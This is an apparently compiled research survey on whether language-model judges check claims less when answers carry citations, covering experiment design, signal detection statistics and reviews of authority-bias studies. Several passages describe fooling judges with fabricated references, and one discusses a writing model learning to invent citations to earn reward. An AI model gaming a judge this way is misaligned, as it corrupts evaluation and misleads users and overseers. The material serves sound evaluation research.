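# Do language-model judges check claims less when citations are attached? Experiments, human comparison and evaluation design

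## What a language-model judge does, and what lower scrutiny would mean

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates answers, usually ones that another language model wrote. Its operator gives it a question, one or more answers and instructions on what to look for, and it returns a score, a preference, or a decision to accept or reject. Operators use these judges because models write much faster than people can read, and because many questions have no answer key that a simple program could mark against. Many of the answers include citations, which may be sound, irrelevant or invented. The worry is that a citation makes the judge check the claim less carefully, but "less carefully" can mean several things.

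Judges grade answers on benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare their systems, and they also steer training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long research answers with citations, using a judge model to supply the reward. For each question, the judge received a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and marked the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each. Training aimed to raise the weighted total, divided by the sum of the positive weights, alongside a separate reward for citations that support their claims. A lenient judge used this way can distort a ranking and also affect what the writing model learns. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model under five different judges and found a substantial spread in the scores.

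Language-model judges also check answers just before they reach a user. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) describes the need for this check in collections of contracts, regulations and technical standards, where an answer can quote a provision correctly and still be wrong because a later document has replaced the quoted one. A mistake by the judge directly affects the user, who may have no reason to check the answer again.

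### Picking a winner, or ruling on one claim

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In a single-claim verdict, it sees one claim and accepts or rejects it. Scoring a single answer belongs with the single-claim verdict, because setting a pass mark, such as 7 out of 10, turns the score into an acceptance or rejection. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise ranking is central to collecting preferences, while single-answer scores are used for reward modelling, rubric-based grading and educational feedback.

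A citation can affect pairwise comparisons and single-claim verdicts differently, so findings from one task need to be tested on the other before they are applied to it. In a pairwise comparison, the judge has to name a winner even when both answers are false, so a citation can only shift credit from one answer to the other. If the judge picks the cited answer more often, the citation may have made that answer more credible, or it may have made the uncited one look weaker by comparison. The operator can't tell from this result whether the judge would have approved either answer on its own. In single-claim verdicts, a citation can raise or lower acceptance across all claims. A citation could also tip a close comparison without changing any single-claim verdict, because the judge would have accepted both answers anyway.

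### One claim, four citations

An answer might present the claim "Barn owls catch fewer voles on windy nights" (invented for this example) in any of four ways. Two checks distinguish them. An existence check tests whether the cited work exists and matches its description, and a support check tests whether the work backs the claim.

| Case | What follows the claim | Existence check | Support check |
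|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | Nothing | Nothing to look up | Nothing to read |
| Supporting citation | A real field study that counted the voles owls caught, and found fewer on windy nights | Passes | Passes |
| Irrelevant citation | A real paper on the best height for owl nest boxes | Passes | Fails |
| Fabricated citation | An author, a year and a journal in the proper format, but no such article | Fails | Cannot begin |

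The three cited versions can look equally respectable to a judge that sees only the text of the answer. References follow rigid templates, and *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations, observes that language models reproduce these easily, so an invented entry looks like an authentic one. The practical definition of fabrication therefore depends on a search. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated when no authoritative source matches all its essential details, including title, authors, venue and year. Some entries are borderline, such as a real article with the wrong year, which most readers would call a minor error.

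A claim can be true even though its citation is fabricated, or turn out to be false even though a real study supports it. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) presents a large benchmark that varies the two separately. Its claims are true or false, its citations are real or fabricated, and each claim also appears with no citation. The general-knowledge claims came without usable references, so their "real" citations use details borrowed from law, science and medicine. These are better thought of as irrelevant citations than as supporting ones.

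### Three things that lower scrutiny can mean

Authority bias, the usual name for this problem, means giving a statement more credit because of its apparent source, regardless of the evidence for it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an answer that claims 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and cites a page of a made-up textbook on decimal comparison. The definition does not specify whether the judge also checks the claim less.

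Suppose a judge evaluates 100 true claims and 100 false ones, all without citations, and accepts 70 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones. The judge then evaluates the same claims again, each with a citation attached.

The judge might accept claims more readily. If it now accepts 85 true claims and 49 false ones, it separates true from false about as well as before, but its threshold for acceptance is lower. Alternatively, the judge might become worse at discriminating between true and false claims. If it accepts 60 true claims and 40 false ones, it still accepts 100 in all, so a count of acceptances would show no change, but its verdicts are less informative. Signal detection theory, the standard statistical treatment of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, measures the acceptance threshold with c and discrimination with d'.

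Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which of these has happened. It falls from 70% without citations to 68% under readier acceptance, but it would also fall to 68% if citations made a judge *more* suspicious, so that it accepted only 51 true claims and 15 false ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the usual way of scoring judges in *Beyond Accuracy*, and they consider added suspicion a real possibility. They studied written accounts of how an answer was reached, which, like citations, make an answer look well founded. A fuller account might make a judge less critical, or it might give the judge more assertions to doubt, and they saw no way to settle the matter without an experiment. A test also needs true claims as well as false ones to distinguish readier acceptance from weaker discrimination, because both raise false acceptances, from 30 to 49 in the first case and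 from 30 to 40 in the second.

Lower scrutiny can also mean that the judge skipped a check it could have made, either by looking something up or by working something out. A change in verdicts cannot establish this, because it does not show what the judge did before reaching them. A judge might accept the owl claim with its fabricated reference because it never searched for the article, or it might have searched, found nothing, and accepted the claim on other grounds. A high catch rate does not prove that the judge checked, since a judge that rejected every claim with an unfamiliar reference would catch nearly all the fabrications without opening a page. Verdicts can also stay the same when checking stops, if the judge would have got those claims right from memory.

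A carefully designed test can show that a judge's verdicts depend on the fact that a check would uncover. Shah and colleagues give the judge the same answer twice, first with a question about a date after the cited document was replaced, then with one about a date before. The answer is wrong in the first case and right in the second, so a judge that rejects any answer citing an old document will catch the error but also reject the correct answer. Shah and colleagues also count an error as caught only when the judge gives the right reason, and they compare the judge's performance with a simple lookup in the record of replacements. An operator still needs a log of the judge's searches and the pages it opened to know that it ran the check.

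A judge can only skip a check that it was able to make. Without a search tool, a judge can rely only on its memory to decide whether an article exists, but comparing 3.11 with 3.8 requires no source.

Research on human persuasion has faced much the same ambiguity. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* distinguishes a source's direct effect on agreement, which is strongest when people make little effort, from its effect on how people process the arguments when they make more effort. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, add that a source can also change how much people think, and that people tend to think longer about a claim backed by several sources. So, at least in people, more agreement doesn't necessarily mean less thought.

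### When a citation is real evidence

Accepting a claim more readily because it has a citation is sometimes the right response. Collins and colleagues open with the example of a patient who takes a doctor's advice without first reviewing the literature, which few would call irrational. They work in the Bayesian tradition, where the identity and reliability of a source count as evidence along with the content of the message. On this view, an appeal to authority is reasonable to the degree that the authority tends to be right.

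The same reasoning applies to citations. Suppose a pool of answers contains 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and 60 of the true claims but only 30 of the false ones carry a citation. Then 60 of the 90 cited claims are true, so a citation raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 67%. The absence of a citation lowers it to about 36%, since only 40 of the 110 uncited claims are true.

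In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are true, *a* the share of true claims with a citation and *b* the share of false claims with one, then

P(true | citation) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The ratio of *a* to *b*, here 2, multiplies the odds that the claim is true, raising them from 1:1 to 2:1. Rates of 6% and 3% would have the same effect. The result depends just as much on the starting probability. A claim with a 20% chance of being true rises to 33%, and one with a 1% chance rises only to about 2%. This argument therefore doesn't justify a judge changing its answer about 3.11 and 3.8 because of a textbook reference, since any judge that can do the arithmetic starts far too close to certainty for doubled odds to change its answer.

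A judge that accepted every cited claim and rejected every uncited one, without verifying any of them, would be right on 130 of the 200, or 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. It would also accept 30 false claims.

The reasoning fails when the writer can invent references without effort. Once false claims carry citations as often as true ones, the ratio is 1, the probability stays at 50%, and a judge that follows citations does no better than guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, describes how this could happen in training. A fabricated citation looks just as good as a real one to an evaluator who does not check, and many pipelines leave out checking because it is resource-intensive. A reward for looking well sourced would then teach the writer to look well sourced, whether or not its sources are real. Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly,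 but not proven", since following an instruction to cite could produce the same pattern. Even without this training effect, the ratio falls to 1 if inventing a reference takes no more work than finding one.

The likelihood ratio may even fall below 1. If half of all claims are true, and writers mostly cite the doubtful ones, so that 30% of true claims and 60% of false ones carry a citation, then a cited claim has only a 33% chance of being true. Collins and colleagues use the term anti-reliability for sources like this, whose assertions are evidence for the opposite. So a judge that rates claims as less likely to be true when they carry citations is not necessarily malfunctioning either; whether it is depends on the pool of claims.

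The defence also fails when the judge could have looked the source up and did not. If 54 of the 60 true claims among the earlier 90 have a supporting citation but only 3 of the 30 false ones do, a judge that ran both checks would find that 57 citations pass, and 54 of those 57 claims (95%) would be true. Only 6 of the 33 claims whose citations fail would be true. The 67% was a fair estimate for a judge that could not look up sources, but a judge with a search tool and an instruction to verify has much less excuse for relying on it. Walton's account of expert testimony, as *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* summarises it, has a similar condition. Relying on an expert can be rational when the evaluator has information that helps to answer certain critical questions, including what the expert's field is and what the opinion rests on. A judge can answer very few of these questions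 from a reference it has not opened.

### Should the verdict move at all?

Researchers disagree about what a perfect judge would do when someone adds an unverified citation to an answer. On one view, its verdict would not change. Ye and colleagues run the judge on the original answer and on the altered one, and treat any difference between the verdicts as bias. They require that the alteration not affect the answer's correctness, and a made-up book reference meets that requirement. This standard is attractive because it can be applied without knowing about the wider pool of answers.

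On the other view, citations should move the verdict as much as they are informative in that pool. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) discuss models answering questions, but their general principle applies here. Whether a model should change its answer depends on the support available at the time, and the error is giving an assertion more weight than its evidence justifies. By that standard, a judge that accepts a true claim because of an invented reference may have reached the right verdict for a bad reason. They also warn that suppressing deference has a drawback, because in their experiments the instructions that made models yield less to users also made them take up less from reliable sources. The public also seems to want some movement. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) surveyed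 299 American users of language models, who endorsed the rule that a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source.

Part of the disagreement goes away once the operator specifies what the judge is grading. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge changes its verdict when, and only when, an edit changes the correct verdict. A judge that returned the same verdict on everything would never be swayed by a citation, but it would fail this test because it would also ignore edits that should change the verdict. Whether adding a citation should change the verdict depends on the criterion. If the judge is grading whether it is true that barn owls catch fewer voles in wind, no reference changes the correct verdict. If it is grading whether the answer adequately supports its claims, a supporting citation should raise the verdict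 and a fabricated one should not.

The remaining case is a judge that grades truth but cannot settle whether a claim is true. If its score doesn't move when a citation is attached, it throws away information whenever *a* and *b* differ, so the Bayesian standard is better in principle. That standard is harder to use because few operators know *a* and *b* for their own answers. An experimenter who attaches citations to true and false claims at equal rates has also set the ratio of *a* to *b* to 1, so a judge whose habits suited a different pool of claims will look biased in the experiment. That result is still a fair warning to an operator whose writers can invent references freely. The case for zero movement is stronger in training, because any credit the judge gives to an unchecked citation rewards the writer for adding more of them.

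## How to test a judge with matched answers

A matched test gives a judge the same claim several times, changes only the citation, and compares the verdicts. The operator picks true and false claims, writes each one with and without citations, shuffles the order, runs the uncited version more than once, and analyses the results claim by claim. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library for the general method from RAND, an American research institute. The library takes answers with known grades and makes altered copies. Some edits reverse the correct grade and should change the judge's verdict, while others alter only layout, wording or length and should not. The library also sends exact duplicates to see how much the verdict varies without any edit, and lets a human reviewer accept, correct or reject each copy. The paper doesn't describe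 edits to citations, so the operator has to write those versions, and small mistakes in them can ruin the comparison.

### Choosing the claims

The correct verdict on each claim must come from a source other than the judge being tested. Question sets with answer keys are the easiest source. Khurana and colleagues paired exam questions with their right answers to make true claims, and with a wrong option to make false ones. However, a judge may have seen public questions during training. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) could not rule this out for the public benchmark they used in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*.

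An official record can also supply the answers. Shah and colleagues took theirs from the publisher's index of internet standards, which lists the documents each new standard replaces. They also tried Indian rooftop-solar rules, using an answer key that an AI assistant had drafted, but the key failed their quality checks and they based no main result on it. Newly written claims about obscure or recent facts avoid the memory problem, but someone has to verify each one.

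The judge's prior knowledge limits how far a citation can move its verdict. If the judge is already certain about every claim, almost any citation will look harmless. If it has no relevant knowledge, it accepts true and false claims equally often even without citations, so adding them can't make it worse at telling the two apart. The operator can run all the claims uncited first, sort them into bands by how often the judge gets them right, and report the effect of citations within each band. The baseline should come from a separate set of uncited runs, because some claims land in the top band by luck and will look worse on the next run with or without citations.

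### Writing the versions

The smallest useful set is an uncited version of an answer and one with a fabricated citation. Adding versions with supporting and irrelevant citations shows whether the judge responds to what the reference is about or just to its presence. A program can insert references from a fixed template, which leaves the rest of the answer untouched but may make every item look alike. Khurana and colleagues reduced that risk with 40 templates that put the reference before, inside or after the claim, or in a footnote. A language model can write more natural versions, but it may change the content.

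A citation rarely changes only one thing, and several other differences can pass for its effect.

| Confound | How it imitates a citation effect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Added length | A reference adds words, and some judges prefer longer answers | A version with a filler sentence of equal length |
| Scholarly tone | References tend to come with formal wording | A version in the same tone with no reference |
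| Position in a pair | Some judges favour whichever answer comes first | Each pair in both orders |
| Prior knowledge | The judge already knows the answer, so the citation has no room to act | Results by band of uncited performance |
| Two edits at once | The correct answer gets worse while the wrong one gains a citation | One edit at a time |

Neutral filler is hard to write. Repeating sentences doesn't work, because a judge would be right to mark the answer down. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses repetition as an edit that makes an answer strictly worse. Chen and colleagues, who studied whether judges notice meaningful edits, had a model pad sentences and found that it kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. For 67% of 46 padded or elaborated sentences, most of the human annotators thought the edit had changed how much the sentence claimed. Three rewrites of the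 instructions did not stop this. An automatic filter for a fixed list of phrases brought the figure down to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes the claim, and Chen and colleagues dropped both of their length edits. Using several different fillers at least prevents one odd sentence from determining the result.

The alternative is to correct for length statistically. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether judges prefer answers from their own model, does this by adding a length term to a regression. The method suits existing answers that can't be rewritten. It is weaker in a citation test because every cited answer is longer than its uncited version, so the regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of citations only if answers also vary in length for other reasons.

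To control for tone, the operator can rewrite the owl claim from the previous section in journal style, as "Barn owls (*Tyto alba*) capture fewer voles on nights with high wind". The operator can then test each wording with and without a reference. The formal version should not say "studies show", because that phrase appeals to authority even without a reference.

Pairwise tests are hard to interpret when both answers change at once. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a model to remove signs of authority from the better answer and add them to the worse one. A second model then discarded pairs in which the better answer no longer seemed better, leaving 380 of 500. The test is demanding because the cue always favours the worse answer. But if the judge's choice changes, the operator can't tell whether the worse answer gained credit or the better one lost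 something useful, such as a genuine reference. The filter doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the better answer may have stayed ahead by a smaller margin. Testing all four combinations (a citation on neither answer, only the worse one, only the better one, or both) separates these effects.

Human raters can check whether an edit is neutral. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three graduate students compared 250 original answers with copies that carried a marker of authority or another irrelevant cue. The analysis used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference larger than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which could just mean that there were too few ratings. The difference in the raters' scores stayed within that margin, while the judge's score fell by 0.79 when the authority marker was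 present. A matched-answer test therefore has to allow for the possibility that citations lower a judge's score.

### Crossing truth with citation status

Each kind of citation should appear equally often with true and false claims, as in Khurana and colleagues' four-way design. Suppose an operator tests judges only on 100 false claims with fabricated citations. A careful judge rejects 95 of them. A judge that rejects nearly anything with a citation also rejects 95, so the two get the same score. If the operator also tests 100 true claims with fabricated citations, the careful judge might accept 80 of those and the other judge only 5. The second judge accepts true and false claims at the same rate, so its verdicts don't help distinguish between them.

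In a pilot, Shah and colleagues compared dates and found a judge much like this. It objected to almost every old document, whatever date the question gave.

Few false claims are supported by a real study, so most can't be given a supporting citation. Supporting citations are still worth attaching to the true claims, because a judge that grades sourcing as well as truth has good reason to reject a true claim if its reference is fabricated, and a sound reference removes that reason.

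Averaging steadiness and responsiveness into one score makes the result ambiguous again because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a judge that never changes its verdict gets the same average as one that changes it after every edit. Their seven judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. The average, 63%, would not show how rarely they responded to a change in the claim.

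### Order, and the judge's own noise

Each verdict should come from a fresh conversation, so that the judge never sees two versions of a claim together. The operator should also mix the versions throughout the run, because the company hosting a model may change it from one day to the next. Usami and colleagues spread their matched items over twelve time blocks and fixed the order before the first call. Settings should also stay the same. Cacioli (2026) found in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, affected both discrimination and threshold.

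In a pairwise test, the cited answer should come first as often as second. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Randomising the order needs only one judgment per pair, and the effect of position balances out over many pairs. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, but it also shows whether each choice followed the position or the answer. Usami and colleagues did this with 60 pairs of equally good answers, for which a tie was the right verdict. Llama-3.1-8B chose a winner every time, and in 58 pairs it chose the same position in both orders. Qwen2.5-14B also chose a winner nearly every time, but it favoured the same position in 32 pairs and the same answer in 27. Only a consistent preference for the same answer could be due to a feature of the text, such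 as a citation.

Repeating the uncited version shows how often verdicts change when the input stays the same. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times and found that on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that question. If a judge departs from its usual verdict 14% of the time, two single runs will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). An operator who ran the uncited and cited versions once each could see about a quarter of the verdicts change even if the citation had no effect. The study was small and used two older models. Its pairs were deliberately close, so verdicts should be steadier in clearer cases. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it.

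Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can also make the verdict steadier. Yagubyan needed 11 runs, on average, for the vote to match the 50-run result with 95% probability. But a majority vote can accept answers at a different rate than a single run does, so an operator who runs the judge once per answer in practice should measure its single-run acceptance rates, averaging over any repeats.

### Acceptance rates, d' and c

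For single-claim verdicts, everything starts from the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims accepted. Signal detection theory treats each claim as giving the judge some amount of evidence, and the judge accepts when that amount passes a threshold. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the average evidence for true claims and for false ones, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages:

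d' = z(true accepted) − z(false accepted)

c = −(z(true accepted) + z(false accepted)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A positive c means the judge is strict, and a negative c means it is lenient.

In an invented example, a judge sees 100 true and 100 false claims, first without citations and then with fabricated ones. The table shows two possible results.

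| Condition | True accepted | False accepted | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited | 80 | 20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Result A, fabricated citations | 88 | 32 | 78% | 1.64 | −0.35 |
| Result B, fabricated citations | 80 | 40 | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |

In result A, z(0.88) is 1.175 and z(0.32) is −0.468, so d' is 1.64 and c is −0.35. The judge has become more lenient, but it separates true claims from false ones almost as well as before. If its pass mark were raised until c returned to 0, it would accept about 79 true claims and 21 false ones, which is nearly the same as its result without citations.

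In result B the judge accepts twice as many false claims but no more true ones. Its threshold has fallen by nearly as much as in A, so c alone would not distinguish the two results. But d' has also fallen, and a stricter pass mark can't restore it. If c returned to 0, this judge would accept about 71 true claims and 29 false ones.

Real models can have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied the same formulas to tests of whether a model should take an action, such as calling a software tool. On one test, gemma-2-9b averaged 65% accuracy and Phi-3.5-mini averaged 64% across cases that needed the tool and cases that did not. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many that did not need it.

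Dong and colleagues also warn that a value of c calculated from ordinary true-or-false labels depends on the mix of examples. The operator should therefore compare c between versions of the same claims, not with a figure from another benchmark. A strict c can also come from a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues reversed their question so that "No" became the answer in favour of acting, and found that this preference accounted for most of the apparent caution in 4 of 16 models. The operator can test a judge for the same preference by asking in half the runs whether the claim is true, and in the other half whether it is false.

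Calculating d' from one pair of rates assumes that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for true and false claims. If that's wrong, a change of threshold alone can look like a change in discrimination. The operator can check this with Chen and colleagues' approach, which collects a score from the judge and applies the cut-off afterwards. Trying many cut-offs shows how the two acceptance rates change together. Rewording the instructions is a poor substitute. When Usami and colleagues gave one judge a stricter prompt, it stopped reporting preferences between equally good answers, but its success at picking a slightly better answer dropped from 94% to 50%. They could not establish whether the prompt had changed only the threshold.

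When a judge accepts all or none of the claims, z is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of claims before calculating the rate.

### Comparing verdicts claim by claim

The totals in result A don't show how many individual verdicts changed. False acceptances rose from 20 to 32, and one way to get there is for 15 false claims to flip from rejected to accepted while 3 flip back. The exact McNemar test ignores the 82 claims whose verdicts stayed the same. If the citation had no effect, each of the 18 changed verdicts would have been as likely to go one way as the other. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3, in either direction, is

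*p* = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.008.

If 27 claims had flipped to accepted and 15 had flipped back, the net rise would still be 12, but *p* would be about 0.09. The same increase is weaker evidence when the judge is noisier. Shah and colleagues note that at least six verdicts must change for *p* to fall below 0.05, and if only six change, they must all change in the same direction. An operator who tests several judges or several kinds of citation needs a stricter threshold for each test, which Shah and colleagues set with the Holm correction.

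Counting flips in only one direction exaggerates the effect of an edit. Zhou and colleagues' main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after an edit. Across twelve kinds of edit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 of 3,777 correct verdicts to wrong ones, or about 10%. But it also changed 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only two percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. Zhou and colleagues report both directions. The robustness rate, a common score in pairwise studies, has a related weakness. It measures how many verdicts stay the same, so it mixes the effect of the edit with ordinary noise.

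A significant McNemar result for false claims means that the judge accepted more of them with citations. It doesn't show that discrimination fell, and in result A it hardly did. To test d' itself, the operator can use a bootstrap by drawing claims at random with replacement, keeping all versions of each claim together, and recalculating d' with and without citations. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference varies. With 100 true and 100 false claims, each d' in the example has a standard error of about 0.2, so the gap between 1.68 and 1.64 is negligible. The gap in result B, nearly 0.6, is about twice what the standard error of the difference would be if the two sets of verdicts were independent, and matching usually makes the estimate more precise. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many claims.

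Running the judge more times on the same claims doesn't make up for testing too few claims. Fifty runs on one claim give a precise estimate of how the judge treats that claim, but very little evidence of how it treats others. For this reason, Shah et al. and Usami et al. both use the item as the unit of analysis, regardless of how many times or in how many orders they show it to the judge.

The operator also has to decide in advance how to handle refusals and unreadable replies. Shah and colleagues count an unreadable reply as a mistake. Khurana and colleagues exclude refusals, which made up less than 2% of replies for every model they tested. Either rule can create a false citation effect if the judge refuses more often when a reference is present, so the operator should report the number of refusals and unreadable replies for each version.

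## When the judge compares two answers

In most pairwise experiments, adding a citation to an answer makes the judge more likely to prefer it, even when the cited work does not exist. The effect is large for some judges and close to zero for others. It is harder to measure than the headline figures suggest, because few of the experiments have all the controls described in the previous section.

### Counting changed verdicts

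In 2024, Ye and colleagues used a framework called CALM to test six language-model judges for twelve kinds of bias. For authority bias, they used 150 pairs of answers from preference datasets covering subjects such as coding, role-play and truthfulness. GPT-4-Turbo invented a source for one answer in each pair. The source was a web address, an interview with a famous politician or scientist, or a book with an author, year and page number. A script added it in brackets at the end of the answer, and the judge compared the two answers again. In the worked examples, the weaker answer gets the source. The judge had to pick a winner, and its instructions mentioned helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy.

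CALM reports two rates. Let *y* be the judge's first verdict on a pair, *y′* its verdict when it sees the same pair again with nothing altered, and *ŷ* its verdict after one answer gains a citation. Over *n* pairs,

consistency rate = (number of pairs with *y* = *y′*) / *n*

robustness rate = (number of pairs with *y* = *ŷ*) / *n*

The table gives both as percentages. The average robustness rate combines the three kinds of source.

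| Judge | Book | Interview | Web address | Average robustness | Consistency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 62.8 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 90.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.1 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 92.5 | 13.8 |
| GLM-4 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 86.6 | 79.6 | 88.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 91.5 | 5.0 |
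| Qwen2-72B | 78.5 | 74.5 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 90.4 | 12.5 |

The gap is a better estimate of the citation's effect than the robustness rate. GPT-4o changed about 21% of its verdicts after the citation was added, but it also changed 7.5% when nothing was different. Which judge looks best depends on the measure. Claude-3.5 has the highest robustness rate, but GPT-4-Turbo has the smallest gap because it was the least consistent judge to begin with.

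The gap is still approximate, because Ye and colleagues give the consistency rate for all 439 preference pairs, while the authority test used 150. If the answers in those 150 pairs were closer in quality than in the rest, some of the gap is ordinary noise. With 150 pairs, each robustness rate also has a standard error of roughly three or four percentage points. The effect is therefore clear for ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Qwen2 and probable for GLM-4, but the Claude-3.5 result could be chance.

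Some effects don't appear in the gap at all. Let *p* be the probability that the judge picks a particular answer before it has a citation, and *q* the probability afterwards. Two uncited runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and an uncited run agrees with a cited one with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The expected gap for that pair is the difference:

gap = (1 − 2*p*)(*q* − *p*)

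If a citation raises a weak answer's chance of winning from 10% to 30%, the gap is 16 points. If it raises the chance from 50% to 90%, the gap is zero, because a first verdict that was equally likely to go either way matches a later one half the time, whatever the citation does. If the citation helps an answer that was already more likely to win, the gap is negative. CALM's preference pairs included a fair number of close calls, with consistency between 86% and 93%, compared with at least 97% on its factual pairs. GPT-4-Turbo's one-point gap therefore doesn't establish that citations had no effect on its verdicts.

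Neither rate shows which answer the judge chose. A judge that switched to the cited answer would get the same score as one that switched away from it, and, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a judge that picked the worse answer both times would count as robust. Ye and colleagues give one example of a switch to the cited answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared two answers about whether extreme poverty had fallen, and it switched to the weaker one after that answer gained an invented web address. But this judge reversed 9% of its verdicts when neither answer was edited, so a single case is weak evidence of the citation's effect.

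Judges can also move in the other direction. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports tests of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The tests added statements of authority to the incorrect answers. On Emerton-DPO, a preference dataset that CALM also draws on, overall accuracy rose by 8%. The paper suggests that the added authority prompted the model to question the claim and check it again. On factual questions, the same kind of model became more susceptible to the authority statements. CALM's robustness rate would fall in both cases, even though the judging got worse only on the factual questions.

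For all six CALM judges, citing a web address changed fewer verdicts than citing a book or an interview. The difference was about ten percentage points for GLM-4 but equivalent to only two verdicts out of 150 for GPT-4-Turbo. Ye and colleagues attribute it to web addresses being short and familiar to the models, but they did not test this explanation. The invented addresses were also made by putting keywords into a fixed template, so they may have looked less like real sources.

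### Wrong answers with invented studies

When a judge compares a correct answer with a wrong one that has citations, every error favours the cited answer. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, using 500 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They told a language model to rewrite each wrong answer with one or two fabricated citations, made-up institutions and academic jargon, without changing the claim. One question is what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong one cites an invented 2021 paper said to have "documented" that phones die.

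The judge received both answers in random order and had to name the correct one without explaining its choice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 78.8% of the pairs, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 71.2%, and Google's smaller Gemma 4 26B on 51.0%, which is close to chance. Gemma may not have been guessing, since a judge that identified the correct answer in half the pairs and chose the cited answer in the rest would also score 50%.

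These models are much stronger than the ones in CALM, and their results look worse. But Yin and colleagues don't report how often each judge was right before the rewriting, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures alone how many errors the citations caused. The citations lowered Claude's accuracy by about one percentage point if it would have got 80% right without them, and by 20 points if it would have got 99% right.

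Another of their tests provides a rough substitute for the missing baseline. It also used 500 TruthfulQA items, but the wrong answers sounded certain and had no citations, while the correct ones were meant to sound hesitant. Claude was right on 99.0% of these pairs, gpt-oss on 92.4% and Gemma on 92.8%, so the judges apparently knew most answers of this type and were rarely misled by a confident tone. Their scores were 20, 21 and 42 points lower, respectively, when the wrong answers had citations and scholarly wording. Drops that large are hard to explain unless the added material had some effect. The comparison is loose, though, because the two tests may not use the same questions, and the rewriting instructions asked for one sentence in the confident version and two to four in the cited version. It also can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the scholarly wording.

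It is also unclear how the correct answers were worded. The main text describes them as unembellished but also says that the rewriting degraded them, and the appendix says that the model made them casual, hedged or unformatted. In the published examples, the correct answer about the phone is plain and unhedged, but one about vaccines and autism starts with "I believe" and ends by saying the writer isn't totally sure. If most correct answers were like the second one, the judge was choosing between a hesitant correct answer and a false one with citations. Claude's 99% in the other test suggests that hesitation alone has little effect on its choices, but hesitation in the correct answer combined with citations in the false one could mislead it more than either would alone.

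The vaccine item has a further problem. Its question is what link Andrew Wakefield's paper in the *Lancet* confirmed, and the answer marked wrong is that Wakefield documented a link between vaccination and autism in a 1998 *Lancet* paper. Wakefield did claim this in a real paper, although the journal later retracted it and he was found to have committed fraud. A judge could pick this answer because it fits the literal wording of the question, without placing any particular trust in the reference. More generally, changing "phones die if overcharged" to "Sokolov documented that phones die if overcharged" turns a claim about phones into one that is partly about a paper. Yin and colleagues checked 50 of the rewritten authority pairs by hand and were satisfied that the facts were unchanged, but a rewrite can keep the original claim and still change which answer fits the question.

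### Warning the judge, or asking it to think again

Yin and colleagues tried three remedies on the same 500 pairs. For the first, they added a warning to the judge's instructions. In it, they defined authority bias, told the judge that fake or unverifiable references don't make an answer more correct, and asked it to judge only the factual content.

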